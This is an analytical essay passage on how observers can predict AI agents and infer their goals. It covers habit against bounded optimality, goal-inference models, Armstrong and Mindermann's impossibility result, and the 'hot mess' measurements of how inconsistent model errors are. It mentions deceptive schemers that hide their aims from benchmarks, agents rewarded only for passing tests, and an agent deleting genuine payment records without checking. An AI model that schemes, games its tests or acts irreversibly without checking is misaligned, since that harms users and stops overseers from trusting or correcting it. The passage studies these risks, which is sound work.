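The prediction also depends on whose losses the observer counts. If training rewarded the agent only for passing the shop's tests, an observer who counted the customers' losses could mispredict the agent even if it were exactly bounded-optimal for its training reward.

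### Predictions if they stay far from it

If habits govern how agents think, an observer needs to know where the habits came from and what triggers them. This includes which tasks the model was trained on, how length affected the reward, what the effort setting changes, and which checks the harness adds. Developers publish little of what they know about this, and they know only some of it themselves.

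Outsiders can still measure the habits. Suppose that at medium effort an agent checks its list in 60% of runs, whatever the possible loss. The chance that it deletes genuine payments is then

0.02 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.92%

An agent that always checked would do so 0.2% of the time. The forecast of 0.92% is usable and requires no theory of why the agent checks when it does, but it holds only for that model, harness and kind of task. A new release can change the 60% without notice. If the agent were near-optimal, an observer could recalculate the forecast from the new price.

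That calculation relies partly on decision theory, because it assumes that the agent will leave alone any genuine payments the check finds on the list. Habit determines what the agent learns before it acts, and decision theory predicts what the agent does with that information. Decision theory can therefore predict an agent's actions correctly even when it fails to predict the agent's choices about thinking.

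This works only if the observer uses the agent's own beliefs and the options it has thought of. Making a backup before the deletion might be better than either checking or not checking, but an agent that stopped thinking before it considered a backup can't choose one. An observer who listed every available option would wrongly predict a backup.

The separation is also incomplete in practice. In Argo-Bench, GPT-6 Astra stopped working on the location reports although it knew its count was unreliable, so its only failure was deciding to stop. In the bonus task, however, it optimized the wrong objective, and an observer who knew the company's true aims would have mispredicted its action as well. Decision theory is most reliable when one option is clearly better and seeing this takes little thought, as when an agent has a list of genuine payments in front of it and an instruction to preserve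 them.

### Working backwards from acts to goals

So far the observer has known what the agent values, but often that is what the observer wants to find out. If an agent deletes the records without checking, an observer who assumes that it weighed the check correctly will conclude that it values the possible loss at less than $167. But a habitual agent at low effort would have skipped the check even if it valued the loss at the full $500.

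A common way to allow for mistakes is to assume noisy rationality. The agent usually takes the better option, and it errs more often when the options are close in value. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), which is about guessing what an agent is trying to do, uses this formula for the probability of an action a:

P(a) = exp(−βQ(a)) / Σ exp(−βQ(a′))

Q(a) is the estimated length of the shortest path to the goal that begins with a. The sum covers all available actions, and β measures how reliably the agent takes the action with the lowest Q(a).

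The formula can mislead badly when mistakes come from habit. In the deletion example, let Q be the expected loss in dollars. With $500 at stake, checking costs $4 on average, including losses from the tenth of errors that the check misses, and not checking costs $10. With $100 at stake, checking costs $3.20 and not checking costs $2. If β = 0.5, the probability of skipping the check five times in a row is about 0.00000024 for an agent that cares about losing $500 and about 0.11 for one that cares about losing only $100. Five skipped checks therefore seem to favour the agent that cares less by about 470,000 to one. But the formula treats the five omissions as independent, and a single habit may explain them all.

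According to Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Owain Evans and colleagues made this point about people in two 2015 papers. People depart from rationality in systematic ways, so their repeated mistakes distort an inference that treats them as noise. Evans and colleagues instead modeled particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and inferred the biases and the preferences together. For the deletion, an observer would include the hypothesis that the agent checks only at high effort, and would then have to watch the agent at more than one effort setting.

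Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the limits on planning directly in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). Their agent searches for a plan with limited resources, carries out part of it, and then searches again. The observer keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan. After each action, the observer gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely and less to the others. It extends the plans only as it sees new actions, which keeps the computation manageable.

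With this method, the observer can infer goals even from an agent that backtracks or fails irreversibly. For example, an agent might delete the payment records and then search for a backup. An observer who expects good planning would see the deletion as strong evidence that the agent wanted the records gone. If the agent may have planned only one step ahead, the deletion is weaker evidence, and the search suggests that it wanted to keep the records.

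The observer still has to start with some idea of the possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* relaxes this requirement by using the observed actions to generate candidate goals. In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. When it puts "i" on "n", the observer proposes "pink" as the goal, but then the agent puts "t" on "p", which counts against that guess. Like Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method, this one has to assume a model of how the agent plans, and these models were written for simple search problems. A language model that checks its work because the prompt contains the word "careful" may not fit any of them.

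### Why behaviour alone can't separate limits from preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and limits. If π is the agent's policy, meaning what it does in every situation, then any explanation of its behaviour must satisfy

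p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. An agent that deletes the payment records may thus want to keep them, want to destroy them or want nothing at all, depending on the planner one attributes to it. More observation doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

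Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior isn't enough to identify what the agent wants. One explanation might be that the agent wants to protect the records and plans imperfectly. A second explanation can reverse the sign of everything the agent wants and add a planner that reverses it back before planning. This second agent wants to destroy the records but plans as if it wanted to protect them, so it behaves identically, and describing it takes only a few extra symbols. Explanations that are plainly empty can be even simpler, such as one that says the agent wants to do whatever it does.

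The formal result about simplicity depends on measuring description length in a reasonable language, and Armstrong and Mindermann leave "reasonable" partly to intuition. They also give only informal arguments that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the empty ones. These gaps don't change the practical conclusion that observers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what agents are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People evidently share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone has made a mistake.

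Bounded optimality could serve as one of these assumptions. If the observer knows the machine, the tasks and the penalty for computation, then only some reward functions make the observed policy the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this idea for people, calling it resource rationality and metareasoning. They think it could in theory explain many biases as sensible uses of limited computation, but that this would be extremely difficult in practice. It would also assume that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

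Developers of AI agents are better placed, because they know the training tasks and the reward, and can restart an agent from the same state a thousand times with different compute budgets. But the assumption about goals is just as questionable. Inferring an agent's preferences from its training requires assuming that it wants what training rewarded, and anyone investigating its goals probably doubts that.

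Varying the budget allows a weaker assumption, that an agent gets no worse at achieving what it wants when it thinks for longer. Suppose the payment records survive in 70% of runs at a small budget and 95% at a large one. This favours the explanation that the agent wants to keep them, because an agent that wanted to destroy them would have to get worse at it as it thought longer. The assumption doesn't rule out an agent that wants nothing. It can also be false, since Gema and colleagues found tasks on which longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

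### The hot mess hypothesis

These methods all depend on the agent having reasonably stable goals to find. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that very capable systems will have such goals. His "hot mess theory of intelligence" is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He reasons that pursuing only one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. If coherence arguments are right, however, capable agents will remove their inconsistencies.

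His evidence came from a survey in which one group ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Anthropic describes the participants as experts, while *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* describes the exercise as a neat survey he sent to his friends. Either way, the rankings are impressions, and people may see more inconsistency in a university than in an ant because a university attempts much more.

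Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein is one of them. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from run to run. Error-incoherence is variance as a share of the total error. It is near 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and near 1 if its mistakes are different each time.

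They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. Harder tasks also take longer, so they then compared runs of the same task, splitting them at the median length. Variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate.

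Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. The most likely explanation for both results is that the model has often gone off track in an unusually long run, while a larger budget gives it room to correct itself. If so, an observer can treat a long run as a sign that the run may have gone wrong, without expecting a shorter limit to make the model more consistent.

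The effect of model size varied. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers suggest that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

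### What the measurements mean for a forecast

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the share of error due to variance doesn't measure how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it was almost never wrong. A rock would count as coherent because it always does the same thing.

The deletion example shows how serious this objection is. Suppose the right act is to check, and each run scores 1 if the agent checks and 0 if it doesn't. Hägele and colleagues use a squared-error version of the measure for software tests. Under that version, an agent that checks in 90% of runs has an error of 0.10, of which 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 90%. An agent that checks in only 10% of runs has an error of 0.90, of which 0.09 is also variance, so its error-incoherence is 10%.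 For a single yes-or-no outcome, the measure equals the success rate, so an agent's error-incoherence can rise just because the agent has improved.

This doesn't explain the difference between long and short runs, because their success rates were similar. In that comparison, the higher figure means that the model's failures were spread more evenly over the tests, with fewer tests that it failed every time. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* calls the measure "incoherence", but the longer name in the full paper describes it better.

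Other critics dispute what would follow for safety. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggests asking how much a system influences its surroundings, however coherent it is. A comment on Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, calls his argument obviously wrong if it depends on the premise that only a more coherent agent can harm a weaker one. The critical post on the 2026 paper adds that it basically assumes there are no deceptive schemers, models that hide their aims. Such a model could behave well on every benchmark and so show no sign of a consistent hidden goal.

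Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't investigate why long runs are less consistent. They also note that bias can only be measured against a known right answer, and they believe the reward wasn't meaningfully misspecified in any of their tasks. When the reward is misspecified, they expect consistent pursuit of the wrong goal to become the larger share of the error as models improve. The models they tested are also more than a year old.

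The most useful part of this work for predicting agents is repeating a task. If a bounded-optimal agent fails because it never looks for a rare danger, it should fail in much the same way each time. If its failures are scattered, an observer can predict how often it will fail but not in which run. Current models answer hard benchmark questions inconsistently, which suggests that scattered failures are common. But these benchmarks contain few rare dangers, so they can't show how common systematic failures are.

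The distinction also affects how to guard against mistakes in an irreversible step. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to the same question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left bias unchanged. They point out that this is impractical for actions that can't be undone, but an agent can repeat the thinking that comes before the action. Suppose it lists duplicate payments twice and deletes only the records on both lists. If each list wrongly includes a particular genuine payment 2% of the time, independently, both will include it 0.04% of the time. If the agent mistakes that payment for a duplicate because of a fixed habit, the payment will be on both lists and the agent will delete it.
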